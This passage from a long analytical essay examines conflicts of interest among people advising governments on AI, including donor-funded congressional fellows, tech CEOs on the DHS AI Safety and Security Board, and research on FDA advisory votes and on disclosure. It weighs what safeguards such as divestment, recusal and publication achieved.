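Fellows in agencies faced stricter rules if they counted as federal employees, because they were then subject to the criminal statute on financial interests and the one-year impartiality rule. But the impartiality rule covers only matters with named parties, so even in an agency, Blumenthal's fellow could probably have worked on a general licensing scheme without needing clearance over their previous job.

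Neither rule would have treated Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic as the fellow's own. The impartiality rule covers an employee's relationship with an employer, but not with the employer's donors. This limit is reasonable, since almost every university and charity has some donor with an interest in government policy, and a rule that also covered donors would disqualify most outside experts. Disclosure was the better remedy. A host could have published the fellow's name, the subject of the work, the organisation paying the salary and that organisation's main donors.

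### What changed afterwards

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* renewed the criticism of Horizon in 2025. In 2026, Horizon was still recruiting fellows to start in 2027. TechCongress placed 15 fellows in House and Senate offices in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*.

Zwetsloot argued in 2023 that fellowships were too small to be a long-term solution and that government needed permanent expertise of its own. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* made much the same case in 2026, as a way to make Congress less reliant on fellows and industry briefings. Permanent staff would not be paid by outside organizations, although they could still own shares or hold strong opinions when they joined.

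Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that the organisation now worked with many donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna, and that people often confused it with better-known bodies. It does not mention the fellows, and a connection is unlikely because the change came two years after Politico's report. It does acknowledge that the organisation's early "radical transparency" had not "scale[d] well". Instead of one central database, each fund now lists donors who agree to be named and its own selection of grants, which will probably make it harder to trace money as Politico did.

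The funder's links to developers may also become more direct. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reported in September 2026 that Coefficient was a favourite of Anthropic executives. Semafor expected it to become one of the two main channels for charitable money from the Anthropic and OpenAI IPOs. If Coefficient spends some of that money on policy fellows, their salaries will come from people whose remaining wealth may depend on the companies Congress is trying to regulate.

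## Company chief executives on the US Homeland Security AI board

Technology companies supported the congressional fellows through an intermediary. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sought advice from such companies directly by appointing serving chief executives to an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. The members' employers were public knowledge, but the public learned much less about what the members told the department. US ethics rules did not require them to make disclosures, sell assets or recuse themselves from any matter.

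### Task and members

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to set up the board. DHS's official notice, *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), gives the board's purpose as advising the Secretary on how critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water and telecommunications, could use AI securely. The board might consider, for example, what safeguards a power company needs before using AI to help balance the grid. The board could only advise and did not test models.

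Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas announced 22 members of the board on 26 April. Three ran frontier AI developers or their parent companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Adam Selipsky of Amazon Web Services ran companies that rent out computing power. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest backer, and Amazon had invested in Anthropic. FedScoop's list of members includes the heads of two chip makers whose sales depend heavily on AI companies' spending, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of Advanced Micro Devices.

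An Associated Press story in the Dayton Daily News also lists the chief executives of Adobe, IBM, Delta Air Lines, Northrop Grumman and Occidental Petroleum. This brings the total to at least 12 company heads, a majority of the board. Their interests differed, since an airline, for example, mostly buys AI and would bear some of the losses if it failed.

The public officials on the board included Maryland governor Wes Moore, Seattle mayor Bruce Harrell, and White House science adviser Arati Prabhakar. Stanford AI scientist Fei-Fei Li also joined. The Stack names two civil rights leaders, Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights.

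### A tie that came with the seat

Amodei joined the DHS board as Anthropic's chief executive and stayed in that job. DHS wanted him because he ran the company, so it would have had no reason to invite him if he had given up that tie. Hogarth, by contrast, could sell his Anthropic shares, and Christiano could leave Anthropic's trust before he joined the government.

The members' statements show how closely they identified the seats with their companies. Selipsky was evidently speaking for Amazon Web Services when he wrote that "AWS supports" responsible AI and added, "We appreciate the opportunity to serve as an inaugural member". His statement appeared in the DHS press release, carried by SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024).

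Divestment would have done little to remove the conflict of interest, because a chief executive who owned no shares would still have a duty to pursue the company's interests and could lose the job for neglecting them. Recusal would have been impractical because it would have left the chief executives with little to do on the board. If the board discussed whether developers should accept outside audits before selling AI to water companies, for example, Altman, Amodei and Pichai would all have had an interest in the answer.

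### Representatives without disclosure duties

DHS dealt with this problem through the members' legal status. Its notice provides for up to 35 "Representative Members only" and rules out special government employees, so few federal ethics rules applied to the members. As a board member, Altman had no legal duty to declare his investments, give any of them up or withdraw from discussions about OpenAI.

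"Conflict of interest" is an awkward description of the chief executives' position, because a conflict requires a public duty that a private interest could influence, and they were there to speak for their companies. Mayorkas, who chaired the board without a vote, had the public duty because he had to decide how much of their advice to accept, so the danger was regulatory capture.

Representative status suits Pichai better than it suits Li, an academic scientist who does not obviously represent anyone. The executive order had asked for AI experts from universities as well as companies. If DHS had classed Li as a special government employee, she would normally have filed a confidential disclosure form. Because it classed every outside member as a representative, DHS went without that information about the academics too.

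Under the status, the public also learns only about the interest that comes with a member's job. For example, the head of a software company who privately owned a large stake in an electricity supplier would not have to disclose that stake, even while advising on AI in power stations.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires advisory committees to hold open meetings, keep minutes and make their records available. DHS exempted its AI board from the Act, citing "the sensitive nature of the subject matter".

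This argument had some merit, since a discussion of how attackers might use AI to shut down a water supply should not be public. But the Act already lets agencies close sensitive meetings, and the full exemption also covered less sensitive ones, such as a discussion of which safety duties developers should accept. DHS promised a balanced membership, but outsiders would find that hard to enforce because the board was exempt from the Act. Openness arguably mattered more here than on an ordinary committee, because when members may argue for their employers, the natural safeguard is to let everyone else see what they argue for.

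### Complaints about who was missing

Some published criticism concerned which AI companies had seats. ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* reported unease that the board had too few members from the open-source side of the industry. Anyone can download and run an open model, while the developer of a closed model controls access to it. Developers of closed models could gain if DHS came to see open models as dangerous. They could, for instance, recommend that infrastructure operators use only models whose developer can monitor every request, which would exclude many open models.

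The board leaned towards companies that made most of their money from closed models, but it also included IBM, which had helped Meta found an alliance to promote open AI. DailyAI pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, whose companies had released open models, were absent. It also described the models from OpenAI, Microsoft, Alphabet and Anthropic as all proprietary, which was overstated because Google had released its open Gemma models two months earlier.

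Mayorkas told reporters that he had deliberately left out social media companies. That explains why Meta and X were missing, but it is a weak reason for a board on infrastructure. Meta was one of the largest developers of AI models, and a water company could run one of those models without using Facebook. Alphabet and Microsoft, which were represented on the board, also own large social platforms, YouTube and LinkedIn. None of this shows that the chosen companies influenced the selection.

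Mayorkas defended the board's membership mainly on practical grounds. In a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, he said the board would concentrate on "practical solutions" and that it was "very important to bring key developers" to it. The companies did know things about their models that DHS could not easily learn elsewhere. But he could have invited them to share that knowledge at a public hearing and left the advice itself to people with less at stake.

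Mayorkas expected members to carry out the board's recommendations in their own organisations, and a serving chief executive, unlike a former employee or an academic, can order a company to change its practices. This is probably the best argument for giving Altman and Amodei themselves permanent seats, but it depends on what the board recommended and whether their companies changed anything.

The civil society members offered some protection against advice that suited only the companies. Hewitt and Wiley could object, for example, if the board ignored the risk that an AI system would discriminate when deciding who received a public service. But the company heads had a majority, and because there are no public minutes, it is unclear how often the civil rights leaders disagreed with them or what concessions they won.

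### The November 2024 framework

The board first met in May 2024. On 14 November DHS published the main result of the board's work, the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. It divides responsibilities among cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and the public sector.

The DHS framework was not binding. *DHS releases AI safety framework focused on critical infrastructure* (Livesay, 2024) quotes the framework's description of itself as a set of actions that organisations "can consider, adapt, and implement". The framework set no penalty for developers that ignored it, and DHS set up no inspections to check whether they followed it.

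Much of the framework was also familiar to the largest developers. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the framework was meant to "complement and advance" existing practices, including those commitments. The left-hand column below follows the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary of the developers' responsibilities.

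| Developers' responsibility in the framework | Closest White House commitment of July 2023 |
|---|---|
| Manage access to models and data | Protect unreleased model weights from theft |
| Evaluate real-world risks and support independent assessments | Test models before release, partly through outside experts |
| Maintain a process for reporting and fixing vulnerabilities | Make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities |
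| Distinguish AI-generated content | Develop watermarks or similar labels |
| Give customers and the public meaningful transparency | Publish models' capabilities and limitations |
| Monitor models for unusual or hostile activity | No close equivalent |

OpenAI and Microsoft had already acted on even the last responsibility. In February 2024, they described how they found and closed accounts used by state-backed hackers. The framework could have meant more changes for smaller developers that had made no such promises, and it extended the advice to power companies, hospitals and other users of AI. But agreeing to it required few obvious changes from OpenAI or Anthropic.

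This overlap is weak evidence of capture. DHS could have reached a similar list without executives on the board, because people had been recommending these precautions for some time. A better test would be how the framework divided responsibility between developers and their customers. If a model's mistake cuts off a town's water, the developer would prefer the water company to be responsible for missing it. Under the framework, as Baker McKenzie summarizes it, developers should evaluate real-world risks, and operators should test the systems they use and keep humans in charge. That division looks reasonable, but no published minutes show whether an earlier draft gave developers more responsibility.

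Mayorkas openly described industry as "intensely engaged" and "very, very helpful" in keeping the guidelines practical, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. He also said all 23 members supported the result. (DHS had announced 22 in April, so he may have been counting himself.) Unanimity could mean that the civil rights leaders got much of what they wanted, and the framework does include a warning to public bodies against funding discriminatory technology. It could equally mean that the framework, being voluntary, imposed too little on anyone to be worth opposing.

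Mayorkas's remarks about regulation give critics more evidence. In Government Technology's *DHS Issues Guidance on Adopting AI in Critical Infrastructure*, he suggested that wide adoption of the framework might help to delay or prevent premature regulation that could "suffocate our inventiveness". Companies facing new rules would welcome that outcome, and several had just helped to write the framework. But Mayorkas may have held this view before he met the board, and the framework recommended using law and regulation to advance AI standards. No public evidence shows that the chief executives persuaded him to oppose any particular rule.

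### Dismissal in 2025

The board ended before anyone could tell whether its members would follow their own advice. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the executive order that had created it. The same day Benjamine Huffman, the acting Secretary, ended all memberships of DHS advisory committees. His memo, quoted in Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’* (2025), referred to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and contained no complaint about industry influence.

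Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), asked the new Secretary, Kristi Noem, on 29 January to reinstate the members or appoint qualified replacements. He argued at length for the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating a Chinese hack of American telecommunications companies. He mentioned the AI board only in his list of affected committees.

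Noem instead abolished the AI board and seven other advisory bodies, effective 7 March. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) attributes the decision to a presidential order to reduce the federal bureaucracy. It cites the Federal Advisory Committee Act among the powers used, although DHS had exempted the AI board from that Act the year before. The notice covers all eight bodies, so DHS may have used the same wording for each.

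The chief executives lost their seats about nine weeks after the framework came out. Mayorkas had predicted that the document would "endure" even if the board did not, and the termination notice did not withdraw it. The companies could keep following it or ignore it, and DHS does not appear to have published any check on which companies followed it.

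## Whether the safeguards worked, and how the cases compare

The chief executives on the Homeland Security board never had to sell or declare anything, while Ian Hogarth gave up shares that would have made him much richer. The other cases fall between these two. The last column of the table lists what the public could check without relying on the government's account.

| Case | Main tie | Who raised it | Mitigation | Public disclosure | What an outsider could check |
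|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Financial: shares in AI companies, and a venture firm | Lords and Commons committees, from September 2023 | Sale of most in-scope shares at the June 2023 price; some recusals | General promise in June 2023; companies named on 18 October 2024 | Company names and main terms, but not sale dates, values or buyers |
| The Taskforce's other advisers and researchers | Professional: jobs at developers. Financial: research grants | The Citizens and Byline Times, October 2023 | General promise to follow DSIT policy | No individual declarations known | Past jobs and some grants, but not shares or recusals |
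| Matt Clifford | Financial: technology shares. Later professional: a job at Anthropic | A freedom of information request, 2024; Democracy for Sale, 2025; MPs, 2026 | Freeze on trading, sale of Faculty shares, recusals; resignation from ARIA | 10 October 2024; fuller list in March 2025 | Company names, but not values |
| Paul Christiano | Professional: OpenAI and Anthropic's trust. Also an intellectual commitment | Anonymous sources in VentureBeat, March 2024 | Left the trust; no recusal published at the time | Some past roles in April 2024, without the trust | His career, but not his finances |
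| Fellows funded by Open Philanthropy | Financial, but mostly between the funder and developers | Politico, October 2023 | Horizon's rules on donors | First group named on the funder's website | That group's names and hosts, but not their shares |
| AAAS fellows in the Senate | Financial: company money through AAAS | Politico, December 2023 | AAAS stood between company and fellow | Law firm's notice, September 2023 | Hosts and some past employers, but not shares |
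| Homeland Security board | Professional: serving chief executives | Trade press, 2024 | None; members sat as representatives | 26 April 2024 | Employers, but not what they advised |

### Shares, careers and outlooks

Hogarth's financial interest in Anthropic ended when he sold his shares. After Christiano left Anthropic's trust, he still knew the people he had helped to oversee, and leaving did not change his view of AI risk. The most either government did about its advisers' views was to appoint some people with different ones.

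The strictest terms applied to the ties that were easiest to remove, which were not always the strongest ties. Hogarth had to give up a stake in Anthropic that may have been fairly modest. Dario Amodei, who ran the company, advised DHS under almost no ethics rules, although the board he sat on there could only make recommendations.

In 2023, an American official with shares in an AI developer faced a firmer rule on paper than Hogarth did, but the public might learn less about that official's interests. In Britain, a permanent secretary negotiated terms with each prominent adviser, and DSIT published a summary more than a year later. An American employee was bound by a criminal statute from the first day, with no terms to negotiate, but might file a disclosure form that the public could never see. The British public now knows which AI companies posed conflicts for Hogarth and roughly how he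 dealt with them, but whether Christiano owned any of OpenAI when he joined the US AISI is still not public.

Neither government published recusals as they happened, and there is no public list of the decisions that anyone in the table stayed out of. Without such a list, a promise to stay out of certain decisions is hard to assess.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

DSIT kept Hogarth's terms private mainly on grounds of commercial sensitivity. In a dispute in California in July 2024, by contrast, someone outside government quickly named a company and promised to give up his shares in it.

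The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, helped to draft SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's legislature was considering. In *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, published by Pirate Wires, Gorrell (2024) reported that Dan Hendrycks, an executive at the centre, had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that had launched publicly that week. Gray Swan sold AI safety compliance tools, and Gorrell suggested that it was well placed to supply the auditing data the bill would require. If so, Hendrycks's company would have gained customers from a law that his organisation wanted.

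In a statement on the bill, Gray Swan denied that it was, or would become, a compliance auditing company and said its business did not depend on the bill. It nevertheless announced that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", and stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. Fortune (2024) reported that he had made the same promise on X. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so it is not known whether Gray Swan would have profited from it.

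Hendrycks held no public office when he campaigned for a bill, so the rules in the government cases did not apply to him. The public still learned the company's name, that he was giving up his entire stake, and what role he would keep. It did not learn who would receive the shares, when, or what they were worth. A supporter's figure of about $20 million appears on the blog Astral Codex Ten, but neither Hendrycks nor the company seems to have confirmed it.

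The comparison is a little unfair to DSIT. Gray Swan was Hendrycks's own company and its reputation was under attack, so it had a strong reason to publish, whereas Hogarth held shares in other people's companies. A founder may also be able to hand shares back without finding a buyer. But the example weakens the argument that DSIT could not have named anything until every sale was complete, because Gray Swan announced the decision to divest without waiting to report a finished transaction.

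Divestment also left a professional tie in place, because Hendrycks went on advising Gray Swan.

### Votes on drug advisory committees

The closest measured evidence about company ties comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside scientists whether to approve particular drugs. An official reads out the members' financial conflicts at the start of a meeting, and the members vote on the record, so researchers can compare how members with and without company ties voted.

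*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined the transcripts of 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At least one voting adviser declared a conflict at 73 per cent of them. Seventy-six meetings had a usable yes-or-no vote on a drug, and the main comparison covered the 23 that remained after excluding unanimous votes and meetings without conflicts. At those 23 meetings, advisers with any conflict were 1.10 times as likely to support the drug as advisers without one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). At that ratio, if 50 out of 100 advisers without conflicts supported a drug, about 55 out of 100 with conflicts would.

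Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made the result less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but it would not have reversed any outcome. But at a later meeting, in 2005, conflicted advisers did affect the outcome. An FDA committee was considering three COX-2 inhibitors, a type of painkiller, and advisers who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93 per cent of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56 per cent for other advisers. Without the conflicted advisers, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

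Lurie and colleagues also found that advisers tied to a competitor of the drug's maker were 1.20 times as likely to support the drug, although approval might hurt the company they had a tie to. Advisers tied to the maker showed no clear difference, but only 11 meetings allowed that comparison. The researchers suggest, as one explanation, that a tie to any drug company may be a sign of a friendly attitude to the whole industry. If AI advisers are similar, selling their shares removes the financial interest but not the attitude. A friendly attitude can't be assumed of every individual with a tie, however, since Hogarth invested in AI companies and also publicly criticised their speed.

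*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used a much larger dataset of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. Members whose only ties were to the drug's maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting in the maker's favor as members with no ties. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors showed no statistically detectable difference from those with no ties (odds ratio 1.16, p = 0.48). Members who sat on advisory boards for the maker alone had almost five times the odds.

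Odds ratios can make an effect sound larger than it is. The New York Times' *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) gives the same results as probabilities. Committee members overall had a 52 per cent chance of voting for the drug's sponsor, compared with 63 per cent for members with ties only to the sponsor and 84 per cent for those who sat on the sponsor's advisory boards but not on any competitor's. The last figure is still very high. The sponsor may have invited people who already admired its products, in which case the advisory seat did not cause the votes, but anyone choosing an independent panel would still want to know about the seat.

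Pham-Kanter's results suggest that officials should ask how an adviser's interests are spread across companies as well as how large they are. On this evidence, an adviser with shares only in Anthropic is a greater worry than one with equal stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Clifford's hundreds of small holdings therefore look less alarming than their number suggests. Christiano's seat on Anthropic's trust resembles an advisory board seat, the tie with the largest effect, but Anthropic was not his only connection because he had also worked for OpenAI. Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, the press release for the study, adds that members who took honoraria from both a product's maker and its competitors were less likely to support the maker than members without ties.

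Later research has produced mixed results. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak positive link between ties and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but a negative link under a broader one. Cochrane's review *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* (2020) combined four studies of advisory committees and found that reports involving conflicts were 1.20 times as likely to favour the drug or device. The confidence interval ran from 0.99 to 1.45, so the data are barely compatible with no effect. Adding guidelines, opinion pieces and narrative reviews gave a ratio of 1.26 and a clearer result, but 15 of the 21 studies in the review compared documents that may have differed in other ways.

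The Cochrane review found only one study of non-financial interests, which covered 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Guidelines with radiologists among the authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening, but with so few guidelines, the true ratio could be anywhere from slightly below one to nearly five. This is very little evidence about a question that came up repeatedly in the AI cases, but it counts against assuming that only money matters. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter on FDA committees, also treats "intellectual bias" as a separate problem from financial conflicts.

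The drug studies are a good reason to take exclusive ties seriously among people who test AI models, but their percentages should not be carried over to AI, because the jobs and the stakes differ. An FDA adviser usually casts one vote among about a dozen, on a question that somebody else wrote. An AI evaluator may choose the question, build the test, decide how hard to push the model and write the summary. That gives an evaluator's preferences more chances to affect the result, and a chair such as Hogarth has more influence than one voter in twelve. But the AI institutes could not approve or ban a model, so a company usually had less to gain from a friendly evaluator.

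### Does disclosure improve advice?

Most of the public argument in Britain was about disclosure, which experiments suggest can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked participants to guess how much money was in a jar of coins and paid them more for more accurate guesses. Other participants advised the guessers but had different incentives. The researchers tested what changed when the guessers learned about this conflict.

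They found that guessers did not discount the advice enough, and that disclosure could make the advisers more biased. Suppose, with invented figures, that a jar contains £18 and the adviser gains from a high guess. Without disclosure, she says £21 and the guesser believes her, so his guess is £3 too high. With disclosure, she expects him to discount her advice, so she says £27. He subtracts £3 and guesses £24, which is £6 too high.

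The researchers thought that advisers exaggerated partly to make up for guessers discounting their advice and partly because they felt that a warned audience could look after itself. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both explanations in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Cain's dissertation on the same subject describes an earlier experiment in which people's own phone numbers influenced their estimates of when Attila the Hun was defeated. If people can't ignore an obviously irrelevant number, they will probably find it hard to ignore one from an expert, which would help explain why guessers correct too little.

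Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that those experiments often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. The criticism is fair, although Cain is also defending his own earlier result. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy) describes another coin-jar experiment, in which advisers had reputations to protect, and concludes that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. The Taskforce faced little such competition, because a minister had few other sources of advice on a frontier model.

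Results outside the laboratory are mixed too. Deck and Tracy cite research that found doctors in Massachusetts prescribed less of several common types of drug after a state law made drug companies' payments to doctors public. A later federal law had little effect on the average payment and led companies to pay more to fewer doctors.

The coin experiment is a poor model of a government register. In the experiment, the person who used the advice also heard the disclosure. Ministers used Hogarth's and Clifford's advice, and their department already knew about the investments. A register mainly informs journalists, MPs and competitors, who can ask why an adviser attended a meeting or who won a contract. The finding about advisers is more relevant, since someone who has declared everything to the permanent secretary may feel free to argue harder for a policy that suits him. That is a reason to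 add recusal or divestment to disclosure, not to keep the interests secret.

What a disclosure rule requires also matters. From January 2002 the FDA told committees meeting about particular drugs to announce the type and approximate value of each conflict, and whether it involved the drug's maker or a competitor. Lurie and colleagues found that compliance rose to nearly 100 per cent. The rule did not require the competitor's name, and the share of disclosures that included it fell from 54 per cent to 1 per cent. The rule also had little effect on how many advisers had conflicts or had to step aside. DSIT's registers, by contrast, gave the names of companies but left out the values.

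The FDA's rules were weaker on money that reached advisers through another organisation. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* cites an estimate that 68 per cent of patient groups receive donations from drug, device or biotechnology companies, and reports that the FDA has looked mainly at direct payments to members. The Senate's reporting rule for fellows is also weaker on indirect funding.

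Researchers have studied the other remedies much less. In a 2025 review, Graham and colleagues found that studies of conflict-of-interest policies in research had concentrated on disclosure requirements for authors, and they called for evaluations of other policies. The logic of divestment is obvious, but the case for a one-year cooling-off period or a partial recusal rests largely on common sense.

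### Regulatory capture and the shortage of experts

The House of Lords committee worried more about regulatory capture, which could happen even if no one involved owned shares. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, described several ways this might occur. Companies might lobby officials, officials without technical knowledge might come to rely on a small group of industry experts, or everyone involved might think alike. The resulting rules could suit a few companies, for example by making it harder for new ones to enter the market.

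Suppose a government required every developer to spend £5 million on safety tests before releasing a model. OpenAI could easily pay this, but a company with 20 employees could not. Officials who had learned about testing only from people at the largest developers might never notice the problem, even if those people had sold their shares and wanted to prevent a disaster.

Several witnesses shared the committee's concern. Neil Lawrence, the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at Cambridge, told the Communications and Digital Committee that there was "a very serious danger of regulatory capture" by dominant technology companies that preferred closed systems. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned against letting large AI businesses form a "government-protected cartel" on the basis of speculative risks. The Open Markets Institute argued that the largest companies might distract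 policymakers with improbable dangers.

Some of these witnesses had interests too. A venture capital firm that invests in start-ups has a commercial reason to oppose rules that burden them. Lawrence's professorship is named after DeepMind and he had previously worked at Amazon, but he was warning about companies like these, so his ties do little to explain his warning. The committee called the risk "real and growing". Its evidence consisted mostly of such warnings and of signs that industry and government were becoming closer, including the reports about company-funded fellows in Congress. The committee did not identify a British rule that a company had already distorted.

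The committee recommended that DSIT and regulators measure how new policies affected competition, have outsiders challenge proposals before adopting them, train officials better and publish draft technical standards for comment. It did not want the government to stop using industry experts. The recommended measures would be more useful against a shared outlook than any register of interests, because they expose the advice to people who disagree with it. When the peers asked the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, what his department was doing about regulatory capture, he talked about removing barriers for smaller companies and suggested no stronger safeguards.

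The main reply to the capture argument is that governments could not have tested the models without such people. Hogarth told the peers that when he arrived, DSIT had one researcher with a background in machine learning, who had dropped out of a PhD to advise the Secretary of State. Eleven weeks later the Taskforce had ten people with frontier expertise. He said that private companies were offering people like them ten times the pay. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, agreed that most of the leading work was happening in industrial laboratories, and said her own experience in government was that people who understood it were hard to find.

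Lawrence disagreed about the shortage. He said he felt "a little annoyed" to hear about a lack of expertise in government, because he had been working with government for seven years and considered himself at the frontier of the technology. Public money already supported the Alan Turing Institute, a £30 million research programme on trustworthy autonomous systems and a newly announced £30 million hub for responsible AI. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, spent about £7 billion a year, compared with the Taskforce's £100 million. He could not understand why the existing work had received so little attention.

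Lawrence was partly right. University researchers could have checked whether a test measured what it was meant to measure, or whether the results justified the conclusion, without having worked at OpenAI. Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, also noted that the advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. But few academics in 2023 had trained a model on the scale of GPT-4 or searched an unreleased one for dangerous abilities. Universities also took money from the developers, as Bengio's institute did. Lawrence had helped to shape some of the programmes he was defending, so he had an understandable reason to think them undervalued. He still told the peers that he was "very supportive" of approaches like the Taskforce.

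Evidence from the drug committees partly supports both sides. Lurie and colleagues found that 7 of the 16 committees they studied kept their conflict rates at or below 20 per cent, which suggests that agencies can often find experts with few ties if they look hard enough. However, Cooper and Golec found that after Congress effectively excluded advisers with conflicts, the average expertise of committee members fell sharply and votes for approval went up. The rule may therefore have made committees more favourable to drugs, although it was meant to make them more independent of drug companies. There were far fewer experts in AI than in medicine, so a strict ban would probably have caused a greater loss of expertise.

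The shortage of experts is a good argument for hiring people such as Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at two developers, but not for letting them make the final judgment on what the results mean. A former Google DeepMind researcher could have designed a test of a Google model, and a university scientist with no ties to the company could have reviewed the conclusion. This would have used the publicly funded expertise that Lawrence described alongside experience at the developers, which it could not replace.

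### What evidence of influence would look like

To show that a tie changed anything, and not just that it existed, a critic would need to find a decision that would probably have gone differently without it.

A conflict of interest might have altered a test. If the UK AISI had planned to measure how well a Claude model could carry out a cyber-attack, and dropped the test after an adviser with a tie to Anthropic objected, the dated plan and the adviser's messages would be strong evidence of this. The adviser might have had a good technical reason to object, so an investigator would also want to know whether the institute ran the same test on OpenAI's models.

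Comparing drafts might reveal a softened finding, such as "the model gave useful help to novices" changed to "the model gave limited help in some cases". A second laboratory that tested the same model could also provide a check. The British and American institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in 2024, which made it harder for either to soften a result alone. But the joint test was an imperfect check on ties to Anthropic, because each institute had a senior figure with a past tie to the company.

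Favouritism towards suppliers should be the easiest problem to investigate, since governments normally keep records of who bid for a contract, how officials scored the bids and who took part. The obvious agreements to check are the Taskforce's contract with Faculty, a company in which both Hogarth and Clifford had owned shares, and its partnership with ARC Evals, which came from the organisation Christiano had founded.

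The journalists, MPs and peers who raised these cases do not appear to have published an example of an altered test, a softened finding or a contract that an adviser steered to a company. The Lords committee also said there was "no suggestion of a link" between Hogarth's investments and government policy. But most of the documents that could show such conduct are not public, so the lack of examples is only mildly reassuring.

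Even with full access, an investigator might miss a small bias. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need roughly 1,500 votes from each group to reliably detect a difference as small as the one in the 2006 drug study, where support was 50 per cent in one group and 55 per cent in the other. The AI institutes produce far fewer comparable judgements. They could learn more by giving the same test results to evaluators with and without ties, hiding the developer's name, and comparing their conclusions.
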